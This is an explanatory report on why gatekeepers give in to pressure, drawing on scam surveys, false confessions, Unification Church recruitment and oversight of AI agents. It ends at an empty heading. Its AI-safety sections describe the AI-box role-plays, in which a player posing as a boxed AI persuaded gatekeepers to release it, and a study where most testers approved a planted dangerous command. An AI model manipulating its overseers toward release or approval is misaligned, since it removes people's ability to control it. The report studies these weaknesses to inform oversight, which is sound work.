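# What con artists, cult recruiters and interrogators reveal about gatekeeper vulnerability

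## Who is a gatekeeper, and why study con artists, cults and interrogators?

A gatekeeper is anyone whose approval is needed before an action goes ahead, and whose job includes refusing some requests. Banks, courts, hospitals and software projects all rely on gatekeepers. An overseer is a gatekeeper who supervises an AI system by approving its actions, checking its work or deciding on its release. Gatekeepers sometimes fail because they miss something, and sometimes because someone manipulates them into saying yes.

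There is little evidence about how overseers respond to deliberate pressure, and ethics rules stop researchers from treating volunteers as a determined manipulator would. Those rules don't bind con artists, interrogators or recruiters for high-control groups (often called cults, these groups regulate their members' contacts, information and daily life to an unusual degree), and scholars have studied their results for decades. Their targets are gatekeepers of a kind, because they control something the manipulator wants, such as a fraud victim's savings or a suspect's confession, and could withhold it by refusing.

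A bank employee who releases transfers is an everyday gatekeeper, able to hold a payment that looks wrong. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of those who had engaged with the scammer, 20% said that an organisation had tried to step in, often through a bank teller or a wire-transfer clerk, and 51% of these people kept their money. Some fraudsters coach their targets on how to answer the teller's questions.

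A software maintainer decides which changes enter a program that other people run. The person proposing a change is often a stranger, and the change may be long. Once the maintainer accepts it, everyone who updates the program gets it.

A newer kind of gatekeeper is the person who approves an AI agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files as it goes. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before each such step by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that sets in when people click "approve" all day and stop paying close attention. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's longer plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 the company made an automated check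 the default on several subscription plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Four ways a request can succeed

Suppose a caller asks the bank employee to release £40,000 to a new account today, without the call-back her rules require. She might come to agree in any of four ways.

- Persuasion: the caller gives her true and relevant reasons, she checks them, and she concludes that the payment is sound and the exception justified.
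- Deception: the caller is not who he says he is and the invoice is a forgery. Her reasoning may be perfectly good, but she is reasoning from false facts.
- Mere compliance: she still thinks the payment looks wrong. The caller is angry, her manager is out, and she releases the money to end the call.
- Internalisation: under repeated pressure she comes to believe that the rule never applied to this customer. She would defend the release to an auditor, and she may wave the next one through unprompted.

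The categories overlap in practice, since a lie can produce either grudging compliance or sincere belief. The vocabulary comes largely from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) revisits a model from half a century earlier that separated compliance, internalisation and a third process, identification, in which people go along for the sake of their relationship with whoever is asking. Kelman wanted to know when influence produces only a superficial, temporary change and when it lastingly changes what a person believes and values. He used "compliance" only for acting without believing, but this report uses it for doing what another person asks, convinced or not.

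Research on false confessions uses the same division. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innocent suspects who confess to escape a stressful situation, knowing they did nothing, from those who come to think they may have done it. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dead. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a polygraph test, which they said was infallible. He said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and later described a vivid memory of a killing he had not committed.

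The remedy depends on the route. An independent check on the facts can catch a forged invoice, but it does little for an employee who already suspects the truth and gives in anyway. She needs a way to end the call, or a colleague who must also sign. An employee who has internalised the request will not report it, because she sees nothing wrong with it. Persuasion by honest reasons needs no remedy, because a gatekeeper whom no evidence could persuade would be useless for any job that involves judgement.

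### Forewarning and incremental commitment

Forewarning means telling people beforehand that someone will try to influence or deceive them. It should help, and the scam survey is consistent with that. Among respondents who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the rest. But DeLiema and colleagues had no control over who had heard of which scam, and some scams succeeded far more often than others. Fake tax collectors got money from 3% of the respondents who reported them, and fake online sellers from 47%. If the well-known scams are also easier to refuse, some of the gap would appear even if knowing about a scam gave no protection. Trials that randomly assign warnings or training are needed to establish whether they work.

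Incremental commitment is a series of small agreements, each of which makes the next and larger one easier. In a classic 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser showed that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a big one afterwards, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. The effect is smaller than its fame suggests. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), put the correlation at 0.17 even under optimal conditions, and found that the tactic works only with a prosocial topic. A correlation of 0.17 means that the first request accounts for about 3% (0.17 squared) of the variation in who agrees to the second. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct repetitions of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in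 Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. No one has obtained an effect as large as the original since.

The standard experiment has two requests and little at stake, but a long con or a recruitment can go on for months, and by the end the target may have put in savings and friendships as well as a first yes. The small figure is a good reason to doubt that one minor favour always leads to larger ones. We can infer much less from it about how the fortieth step feels to someone who has already taken thirty-nine.

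### The AI-box games

The question entered AI safety in 2002 through a role-play. At the time, people often proposed keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, where it could communicate only with its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "humans are not secure" and that an AI cleverer than any person would persuade someone to release it. Others answered that they could simply refuse. So he offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat, with a doubter as the gatekeeper.

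The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, and he says he had already followed its rules for the AI player. Under the protocol, only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and he has the right to do so. He may resist however he likes, including by flat refusal, as long as he keeps talking for the agreed time. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. A release must be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count.

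Some other rules remove protections that a real gatekeeper might have. The person playing the gatekeeper cannot consult friends or a committee. If he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If he runs a test on the AI, the AI player tells him the result.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July with $20, and both let the AI out. The McFadzean game lasted around four hours, according to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He played three more games after people began to offer stakes in the thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky's *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) reports that he won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped, so gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games.

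These results are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal". Outsiders don't know what was said, so they can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument, to curiosity or to the feeling that it was only a game. The programmer Hal Finney raised a version of this worry at the time, asking what consequences the players had imagined if they changed their minds. He suggested that third parties question future gatekeepers in public beforehand. The players were also far from a random sample. For the early games, Yudkowsky accepted only people who favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. He thought the later players were mostly curious, and he chose when to stop running the games.

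Even if one ignores all that, five games are too few to support a firm conclusion. An exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in five tries runs from about 15% to about 95%. Both losses came in the three games with large sums at stake. Gatekeepers may resist more when they have real money to lose, but we can't establish that from three games. The remaining evidence is a report that a few forewarned people said yes, even though they were free to refuse and had a little money riding on it.

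### Reading the evidence

Most accounts of manipulation describe cases where it worked, because victims write memoirs and courts keep files, while someone who hangs up after ten seconds leaves no record. Researchers who look only at the successes are selecting on the outcome, a mistake that even careful people easily make.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast and tightly controlled their labour movements, and many concluded that labour repression helps growth. Geddes scored repression from 1 to 4 and compared it with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression appeared to explain 56% of the variation in growth among a handful of East Asian countries, but only 7% across a much wider set of developing countries, where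 the slope was slightly negative. Scholars had overlooked the many slow-growing countries that also repressed labour.

Suppose a thousand bank employees get an urgent, angry call and twenty release the money. An archive of those twenty cases will show urgency and anger every time, and a reader will think these are close to irresistible, even though 980 employees felt the same pressure and refused. The reader also can't tell what made the twenty different, because the archive includes no one to compare them with. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that debates about such bias often stall over the proper frame of comparison. For gatekeepers, it is fairly clear that the frame should be everyone who received the request.

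Case archives are still useful because they prove that a thing can happen and preserve the sequence of events in detail, sometimes on tape. But they don't record the total number of attempts, so they can overstate how often pressure works per attempt. False confessions contributed to nearly 30% of the DNA exonerations that the Innocence Project has recorded in the United States. In the broader National Registry of Exonerations, with more than 3,600 cases, 13% of the wrongly convicted had themselves confessed. Both figures are shares of known wrongful convictions, not the chance that an innocent suspect will confess, which Kassin and colleagues say nobody can calculate. The archives can also understate how many people pressure has caught, because they miss people whom prosecutors cleared before trial and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

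Victim surveys can be more informative if they include people who refused. In the scam survey, 47% of respondents never engaged, 30% engaged and lost nothing, and 23% lost money. But every respondent had reported a scam, and the sample leaned towards older people, women and graduates. The median loss was $600, against $152 in the reporting service's annual figures, perhaps because people who had lost more were keener to answer. Victims agreed more strongly than non-victims that they had been under time pressure, but they answered after learning the outcome, which may have affected their memory. Some people counted as non-victims may also not know that someone deceived them, a limitation that *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* acknowledges in its Chinese data. Studies of recruitment into high-control groups usually miss the people who came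 once and left, and only a few researchers have counted them.

In a field trial, researchers make a seemingly genuine request of people going about their ordinary lives and vary one thing at random. This shows how often people actually comply and whether the thing varied affects compliance. It rarely shows what people were thinking, and the researchers have to keep the harm small. The foot-in-the-door studies are field trials.

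Laboratory experiments offer the most control but the least realism. *False Confessions*, a review article, criticizes academic work on the subject for relying mainly on students and volunteers in staged exercises, without the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. A firm that trains interrogators hosts the abstract on its website and has an interest in the conclusion, but the criticism is fair. Kassin and colleagues base their own case on several methods whose results agree, including recordings of real interrogations, court records, surveys and experiments. This is a good answer where the methods do agree, but none of them supplies the incidence rate.

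The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the prompts were probably harmless. So Anthropic tested human approvers by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and swapping one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Because every tester saw a dangerous command, the study gives a real failure rate. However, the setting was artificial, and Anthropic had an automated replacement to promote. Nobody argued with the testers or lied to them about their work, so the study measures inattention, not how well they would have resisted a manipulator.

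For each case, we should ask whether the person knew the danger, had training for it and had the right to refuse, but complied anyway. Few cases meet all these conditions. Anthropic's testers could refuse, but nobody had told them to watch for a dangerous command. The AI-box players knew exactly what was coming and could say no at any moment, but they had no training in resisting it. A bank employee who has taken the fraud course, has the authority to hold a payment, recognises the warning signs and still sends the money would meet them all. A case that lacks one of the conditions may show the effect of its absence, but cannot show that the missing safeguard would have failed.

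## Why do knowledgeable people fall for fraud?

Investment fraud cost Americans more than any other crime they reported to the FBI in 2025, as it had in 2024 (FBI, *2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). Total reported losses were $20.877 billion (FOX 29, *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) attributes $8.6 billion of that to investment fraud and $929 million to "confidence/romance" fraud, though one case can involve both. Many victims never report. *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate, adjusted for underreporting, that American consumers lost nearly $196 billion to all fraud in 2024.

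Some victims know a great deal about money. Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas failed in 2023 after its chief executive, the victim of a long fraud, sent the bank's funds to the fraudsters. Unlike a bank employee with an angry caller on the line, who has minutes to decide, the victim of a long fraud has weeks. Victims often use that time to think hard, but the fraudster supplies most of the facts they rely on.

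### The stages of a long fraud

Fraud starts with a stranger, who may send a message on a dating site or place an advertisement on social media. At this point the target only has to decide whether to reply, which costs no money. In the 2019 survey of scam targets by DeLiema and colleagues, 53% of those who encountered the scam on social media lost money, compared with 11% of those who got a phone call. Part of that gap is probably due to fake online shops, which succeeded more often than any other common scam in the survey.

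The fraudster then builds a friendship or a romance, and an AI system can now write many of the messages. Flack, McKee and Totman (2025), in *Susceptibility to Fraud/Scams Research*, interviewed 15 recent fraud victims in Britain. Some had assumed that a scammer would get annoyed or quickly lose interest, but the fraudsters took their time, connected emotionally and sometimes seemed ready to walk away. By the time the fraudster mentions an investment, the victim has good evidence that this person is patient and kind, and can easily mistake it for evidence that the investment exists.

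The first payment to a fraudster is small, so to a cautious person it looks like a sensible test with a bearable loss. WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* describes two American victims, Karen and Michael, who both began this way and saw their money appear to multiply almost at once. Some fraudsters even pay a little back. But the test can't distinguish an honest broker from a fraudster who is waiting for £200,000, because both would pay out on £200. The victim therefore gains more confidence than the test justifies, in addition to the foot-in-the-door effect, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

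Next, the victim watches the balance grow on a website the scammers control, with no investment behind it. This is false evidence, meaning fabricated facts presented to someone who cannot check them independently. Diligence may make things worse, since a person who checks the account every morning sees the gains confirmed each time. Knowing about volatility or diversification doesn't help anyone tell whether the balance corresponds to a real asset.

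Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* describes how scammers press for more money as a victim's apparent gains grow. Texas Border Business reports on three people whom the FBI reached at this stage. One was about to invest another $1 million, one planned to sell her home to put in $500,000, and one had taken $500,000 out of a retirement account. These victims thought they were adding to an investment that had already worked, though an outsider would see a reckless bet.

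*The psychology of scams* (2009), which Lea, Fischer and Evans of the University of Exeter wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, discusses two habits of mind that encourage victims to keep paying. One is the sunk cost effect, in which people treat past spending as a reason to spend more. The other is "phantom fixation", in which the victim imagines the prize so vividly that the next payment seems small by comparison.

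Fraudsters also discourage outside advice. DeLiema and colleagues note that many scammers tell their targets to speak to no one. Some victims keep the secret without being told to. Lea and his co-authors found it striking that certain interviewees had hidden their decision from family and friends, almost as if part of them knew it was unwise and feared hearing so. Secrecy cuts the victim off from the person most likely to spot the problem. It also makes owning up later harder, because the victim would have to confess to the concealment as well as the loss. Deadlines then shorten the time for checking, and a victim who might be put off by a stranger's deadline may accept one from someone they have trusted for months.

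When the victim eventually tries to withdraw the money, the fraudster makes an excuse and then asks for a fee. Suppose the screen shows $400,000 and the fee is $20,000. The real chance of getting the money is zero, but a victim who puts it at one in ten can calculate that paying makes sense, because a tenth of $400,000 is $40,000. Some of the people the Exeter researchers interviewed did reason like this. They knew something was wrong with the offer and treated it as a long-odds gamble.

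Victims can be defrauded again even after they recognize the first fraud. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes a July 2026 FBI alert about scammers who pose as staff of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) to defraud earlier victims. The scammers now use AI-generated video of FBI officials and copies of the IC3 website. These victims already know they were defrauded and are looking for help, so general suspicion of scams offers little protection from someone who claims to be investigating one.

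### Do victims know less about money?

Two recent surveys suggest that less knowledgeable people lose money to fraud more often. Flack and colleagues surveyed 2,023 British adults and found that 11% had lost money to fraud in the previous twelve months, compared with 24% of those who lacked financial literacy. Fontes and colleagues surveyed 1,004 American adults in September 2025 and found that 22% of people without a high-school diploma had lost money in the past year, compared with 11% of college graduates. The rate was 19% for people with incomes under $50,000 and 10% for those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

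Research on investment fraud in particular often suggests the opposite. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025) cites a 2006 American study in which investment-fraud victims scored higher on financial literacy than non-victims, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The paper's own analysis of a national sample of retail investors found that both overconfident and financially literate investors shared several traits with known victims. The literate investors traded more often than the overconfident ones and held more of their money in shares. This evidence is indirect because the sample consisted of investors rather than victims, and a person can share victims' traits without ever being defrauded.

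Fontes and colleagues found both patterns in the same survey. They asked people whether they would take up an investment that promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return" for five years, which no honest seller can offer. Overall, 63% said they definitely or probably would. The share was higher among investors than non-investors (72% against 52%), and among people earning over $100,000 than those earning under $50,000 (74% against 58%). Yet the high earners had lost money least often.

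The 63% figure calls for some caution because the question was hypothetical and respondents risked nothing by answering. Some may have taken the guarantee as a given, in which case accepting the offer would be sensible. Richer people also have more to invest, so they might say yes more readily to almost any investment question. Still, the result shows that owning investments doesn't reliably teach people to reject an impossible promise.

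Studies link knowledge to both more fraud and less, partly because they cover different types of fraud. On the 2019 survey's five-question financial quiz, people who refused to engage averaged 3.3 correct answers, those who engaged without losing money 3.0, and those who lost money 2.7. But investment-fraud victims made up less than 2% of the sample. Most respondents had encountered scams such as fake technical support, bogus tax demands and online shops that never delivered. DeLiema and colleagues point out that the earlier studies linking higher literacy to victimisation had looked at investment fraud. Someone who reads bank letters with ease may well see through a fake tax demand, but may also have the savings and interest in shares that expose them to investment fraud.

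The type of fraud can't be the whole explanation, because in the British survey people lacking financial literacy were especially likely to lose money to investment and cryptocurrency scams. The numbers are small, though. This group made up 13% of the sample, and 24% of them had lost money, or about 63 people across eleven kinds of fraud.

The British survey also measured literacy by confidence. Flack and colleagues asked how sure people felt about seven tasks, such as budgeting and reading a letter from the bank, and classed anyone unsure about three or more as lacking literacy. Losing money to a fraudster tends to destroy this kind of confidence, and several of their interviewees said it had. In the American survey, only 42% of recent victims felt confident of spotting fraud, compared with 76% of everyone else. Some of the 24% may therefore have become "financially illiterate" because of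 the fraud. People in the middle group also lost money slightly less often (8%) than the most confident (10%), which is odd if literacy protects against fraud.

The chance of losing money to fraud also depends on how many fraudulent offers a person receives, as well as how often they accept one. Suppose an experienced investor gets five fraudulent pitches a year and falls for 2% of them, while a novice gets one and falls for 5%. The investor's yearly risk is nearly 10%, about twice the novice's, even though the investor is much better at refusing. A survey that counts only losses would make knowledge look like a risk factor.

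*The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure* uses survey answers from 6,207 people in Spain to try to separate being targeted by fraudsters from becoming a victim. People with more financial knowledge reported more attempted fraud by email but were no less likely to become victims. People who held more financial products reported more attempts and more losses. The data concern stolen account and card details, so the result may not carry over to a long investment fraud, but it fits the idea that taking part in finance exposes people to fraudsters.

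Some of the evidence that knowledge protects people from fraud depends on an assumption about whom fraudsters target. *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2019) studied 5,698 American adults and concluded that knowledgeable people are better at detecting fraud. It counted respondents as having detected fraud if they said someone had used, or tried to use, their accounts without permission in the past five years, as about a quarter did. This measure works only if fraudsters target everyone about equally, an assumption the paper states openly. If they target knowledgeable people more, those people could report more fraud simply because they were attacked more often. The pattern also appeared among people with few financial products as well as many, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the survey can't settle the question.

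The evidence is mixed for overconfidence, which is usually the first explanation people give. Fontes and colleagues found that 75% of investors felt confident of spotting fraud, although 72% would have accepted the impossible offer. Yet Rand and colleagues found that overconfident investors favoured background checks on investment professionals, while knowledgeable investors did not. In Spain, overconfidence was not clearly linked to becoming a victim, although several earlier studies had found a link.

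The kind of fraud people meet, and how often they meet it, explain the conflict better than overconfidence does.

### Knowing about scams, and having someone to ask

Knowing about investments is different from knowing about fraud. In the 2019 survey, 49% of the people who did not engage already knew about scammers' methods in general, compared with 25% of those who engaged and escaped. Among those who escaped, 71% said they felt that something was not right, by far the most common reason. Only 26% had researched the offer.

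Later American data are less encouraging. Fontes and colleagues found that people who kept up with information about fraud lost money about as often as those who didn't (15% against 12%). They suggest that many people start reading about fraud only after it has happened to them, which would hide any benefit of reading about it. One of the British victims, an 18-year-old whom Flack and colleagues call Ellis, had watched many videos about scams before he was scammed himself. A caller who claimed to be from his bank said he must repay £100 or go overdrawn. Ellis, who had always been terrified of debt, panicked and paid.

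The evidence on isolation is more consistent. DeLiema and colleagues found that people who engaged with a scammer were more likely to lose money if they did not or could not discuss the offer with anyone. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, victims averaged 4.5 and non-victims 4.0. The difference is modest, and losing money can itself make people withdraw. Still, talking to a friend could plausibly help, because the friend has no money in the offer and no relationship with the fraudster.

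### How well do the classic explanations hold up?

Lea, Fischer and Evans interviewed 25 people who had lost money, studied 583 scam letters and other messages, and ran two questionnaires and an experiment. They concluded that scams rely most consistently on appeals to trust and authority and on "visceral triggers", or appeals to basic wants and fears. They also reported that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam and put more effort into analysing the scam than non-victims.

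The finding about effort rests on only 219 usable replies to two questionnaires, roughly 35 of them from victims and near victims. The researchers point out that many non-victims throw a scam letter away at a glance, so they naturally report less effort. Victims were no more prone to the errors that scammers most often try to provoke than to other errors of judgement. This suggests that some people are easier to persuade in general, and gives little support to the idea that victims are especially vulnerable to appeals to authority or greed.

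In the experiment, the researchers mailed 10,000 imitation prize letters in eight versions, varying the size of the prize, the official appearance and the emotional appeal. The plainest version drew the most replies, 148, while the others drew between 109 and 128, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People replied by returning a research questionnaire, without having to send money, so the replies are weak evidence about actual losses. The clearest result was that people who had responded to a scam before were more willing to respond again.

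In *Understanding scam victims* (2009), Frank Stajano, a computer-security researcher, and Paul Wilson drew seven principles from hundreds of scams that Wilson had helped re-create on unsuspecting people for the BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*. They published the principles in a journal in 2011. Three of them are that people absorbed in what they want fail to notice what else is happening, that society trains people not to question authority, and that people relax when others seem to share the risk.

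The programme shows that these cons can work on ordinary people, but not how often. In an episode about a fake recruitment agency, a woman who worked with the police to help fraud victims refused to give any useful personal details. The producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests, so viewers saw the people who complied but not her refusal.

Newer evidence partly supports the principle about authority. Survey respondents who lost money were more likely to have thought the scammer seemed official. ThinkAdvisor's *Why Some Consumers Are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021) summarises interviews with 17 scam targets, in which those who lost money tended to believe that people should not challenge authority and that asking too many questions looks ignorant. But posing as an authority often fails. Two former call-centre workers who had posed as tax officials told the same researchers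 that more than three-quarters of the people who rang back just cursed them. IC3's 2025 figures put losses to government impersonation at $797.9 million, less than a tenth of the losses to investment fraud.

The most useful case for gatekeepers is a con with a counterfeit-detecting pen. A man who claims to be a police officer gives a barman a pen that supposedly writes green only on genuine banknotes. The pen is an ordinary green marker, so when an accomplice later brings in forged notes, the barman carefully checks each one and accepts them all. He knows about forgery and follows his procedure, but the fraudster supplied the test. An investor who checks a balance on a fraudster's website is also relying on a check that the fraudster controls.

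### Victims who reject warnings

There is little direct evidence about people who keep paying after a bank or the police has warned them. The 2019 survey comes closest. Roughly 70 respondents, about half of those who reported that an organisation had stepped in, still lost money. Some of them may have paid before the warning came, so this is not a count of people who heard it and carried on. Stepping in also looks less effective when compared with the survey's other results, since 57% of everyone who engaged with a scammer lost nothing, compared with 51% of those who had an intervention. That comparison is unfair to the tellers, who usually meet people when they are about to pay, but it means that we can't tell from the 51% how many losses the interventions prevented.

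Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has tried calling victims while the fraud is still going on. Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of 'pig butchering' crypto scams* (2025) explains that investigators trace cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers and contact the people who sent them. Most of those people don't know they are being defrauded. An agent quoted in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* said the task was to "disrupt everything that they believe is true". By April 2026 the bureau had notified almost 9,000 victims and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. All three people with large payments pending stopped. The totals are encouraging, but they don't include how many people hung up and sent more money, and the savings figure depends on a guess about what victims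 would otherwise have paid.

A warning can fail because the fraudster has predicted it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her investment is a fraud, and believes that banks warn customers about 80% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones. When her bank warns her, she should raise her estimate to 64%, and she would probably stop. But if the fraudster has already persuaded her that banks dislike cryptocurrency and warn customers about 80% of honest cryptocurrency payments too, the same warning should leave her estimate at 10%, because she would expect to hear it either way. It may even increase her trust in the fraudster, whose prediction has come true. Her reasoning is consistent, but it relies on the fraudster's false claim about how often banks warn honest investors.

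If the fraudster has also coached the customer on how to answer the teller's questions, the teller hears an ordinary story and has less reason to press. Her calm answers give the teller some reassurance, and she takes some herself when the bank lets the payment through.

Fraudsters also warn their victims about fraud. The Office of Fair Trading researchers found horse-racing tipsters whose letters cautioned readers against "bogus" tipsters. Gemma, another of the British victims, had lost money to a scam the year before and thought she had become more careful. A woman who seemed to be from Lloyds Bank rang and suggested moving her money to a more secure account, because there were "lots of scams around". It crossed Gemma's mind that the call was a scam, but she went ahead, partly because her bank had refunded her the first time. The bank refused to refund her again.

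Victims now have to distinguish genuine warnings from these imitations. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents call victims unexpectedly about their cryptocurrency, and the fake agents make the same kind of call. Knowing the details of a payment doesn't prove that the caller is honest, since the fraudster knows them too. A victim can tell the difference only by checking through a route the caller did not supply, such as a telephone number she has looked up herself. That safeguard depends on her wanting to check, whereas payment delays and police powers to block transfers do not.

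## How do high-control groups recruit, and how often do they succeed?

A high-control group can invite a recruit to stay for a weekend or longer. During that time, everyone the recruit eats with, listens to and confides in may belong to the group, so nobody nearby would find its claims odd. The victim of a long fraud, by contrast, usually still goes home to people who know nothing about the investment.

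The best-studied high-control group is the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. In the 1970s its members were a familiar sight on Western streets, where they sold flowers and looked for converts. Outsiders called them "Moonies", a name they now dislike. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, names this church and the Hare Krishna movement as the two that sociologists had studied most systematically. She also warns that such groups differ more than people tend to recognise, so findings about one church may not hold for the rest.

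### From first contact to full-time member

Recruiters often concealed which group they belonged to. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes how the first American members of Moon's church found converts mainly by going to other people's religious meetings and posing as fellow seekers. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Eileen Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 18% of American members admitted they had not realised it was Moon's church until after they had joined. People who would have turned down an invitation from Moon had already befriended the recruiters by the time they heard his name.

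Hosts then gave the guest a lot of warm attention. Sexton describes them smothering people with insincere affection while withholding important facts about the church and leaving no time for reflection. Barker, who attended workshops as an observer, got the same treatment. Members in San Francisco gave her a rose, and members in Liverpool told her her nose was beautiful.

Most of this happened at residential workshops, where the hosts kept guests busy all day and never left them alone. At the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, the rules allowed guests to confide only in assigned "buddies", who were all long-standing members. The New York Review of Books recounts how Chris Edwards, who had loved philosophy at college, went to the church's camp at Boonville, California. When he phoned home, a member put her ear next to his to listen in. By the fourth week he was proudly teaching newcomers,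 and barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group he was a full-time member. Teaching strengthens recruits' commitment, because it is awkward for them to doubt privately what they have just explained to someone else.

Recruits committed incrementally. A dinner led to a weekend, and a weekend could lead to moving in. Lofland and Stark describe a woman who resisted eleven months of pressure before she gave up her flat to live with the members. Within two months of moving, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Barker's *Living Divine Principle* reports that full membership could mean working sixteen or more hours a day without pay or holidays. Each step also tended to separate the recruit from someone who might have objected to the next one, such as a flatmate or a colleague.

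The church does not seem to have needed force. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reports that Barker found no evidence of kidnapping or confinement, and that guests at the workshops got enough sleep. People were free to leave, though leaving could be awkward. In 1975, a Columbia University student insisted on going home after a week at Barrytown. He found that his hosts had never called the taxi they promised. When he called one himself, his backpack went missing and reappeared only after he threatened to sue.

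### How many people joined?

Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, began her study because a member of the Unification Church offered her access. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) explains that it took about two years before she could start on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members for drawing a random sample. She interviewed members for at least eight hours each, lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* (Field) lists the samples as 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

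The comparison groups let Barker check whether the church was simply recruiting unusual people. According to Sexton's review, members were neither madder nor less educated than non-members, and no trait clearly marked them as suggestible. British members had more in common with the British comparison group than with European or American members. One of the clearer differences was that members were especially likely to say they had wanted "something" from life when the church approached them, but did not know what. However, they gave this answer after joining, and Barker notes elsewhere that people's accounts of their own conversions become more selective over time.

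To find out how often recruitment worked, Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join. Most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years.

Other writers summarise her results differently. For example, *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of extracts from the research, reproduces figures from Barker's 1989 handbook.

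| Account | Joined for more than a week | Still members later |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton | 10% | 4% full-time after two years |
| Barker's 1989 handbook, as given in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* | 8% | under 4% after two years |
| Iannaccone | under 25% | 5% full-time after one year |

Sexton's 10% agrees with Barker's own article. The 8% figure may exclude people who joined and quit within days. Iannaccone's "under 25%" is compatible with 10% but misleading, although his one-year figure fits the others. A reasonable summary is that of every 100 people who came to a workshop, about ten joined and about four were still there two years later.

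The rate is much lower when counted from an earlier stage. Iannaccone says that fewer than one in 200 visitors to the church's centres were still members two years later. Barker's handbook put the share who had resisted by the mid-1980s at no less than 999 in every 1,000.

There are good reasons to trust the low figures, even though the church gave Barker her access. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, notes that low figures suited neither side, since the church exaggerated its membership to look successful and its opponents exaggerated it to look threatened. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against cults, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many people left. Barker also points to Marc Galanter's American study of 104 potential converts, which had very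 similar results to hers.

Defenders of the mind-control theory reply that keeping nearly 4% of guests after one overnight programme is remarkable. They say that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when called, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. They have a point about the size of the commitment, because a weekend that leads someone to give up a career has had an enormous effect on that person. But the comparison with Graham is loose, because workshop guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church. Counting from the first visit to a centre puts the church's rate below Graham's 1%, although a group that can keep inviting new guests doesn't need a high rate.

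Barker's 90% figure describes the church after its recruiting methods had improved, but London was perhaps not its most effective site. Lofland had found the church's early recruiting haphazard, but he wrote in 1978 that since about 1972 it had built what might prove to be one of the most effective conversion organisations ever devised. Boonville had a particular reputation for being systematic and successful, and some English members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics.

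### The brainwashing dispute

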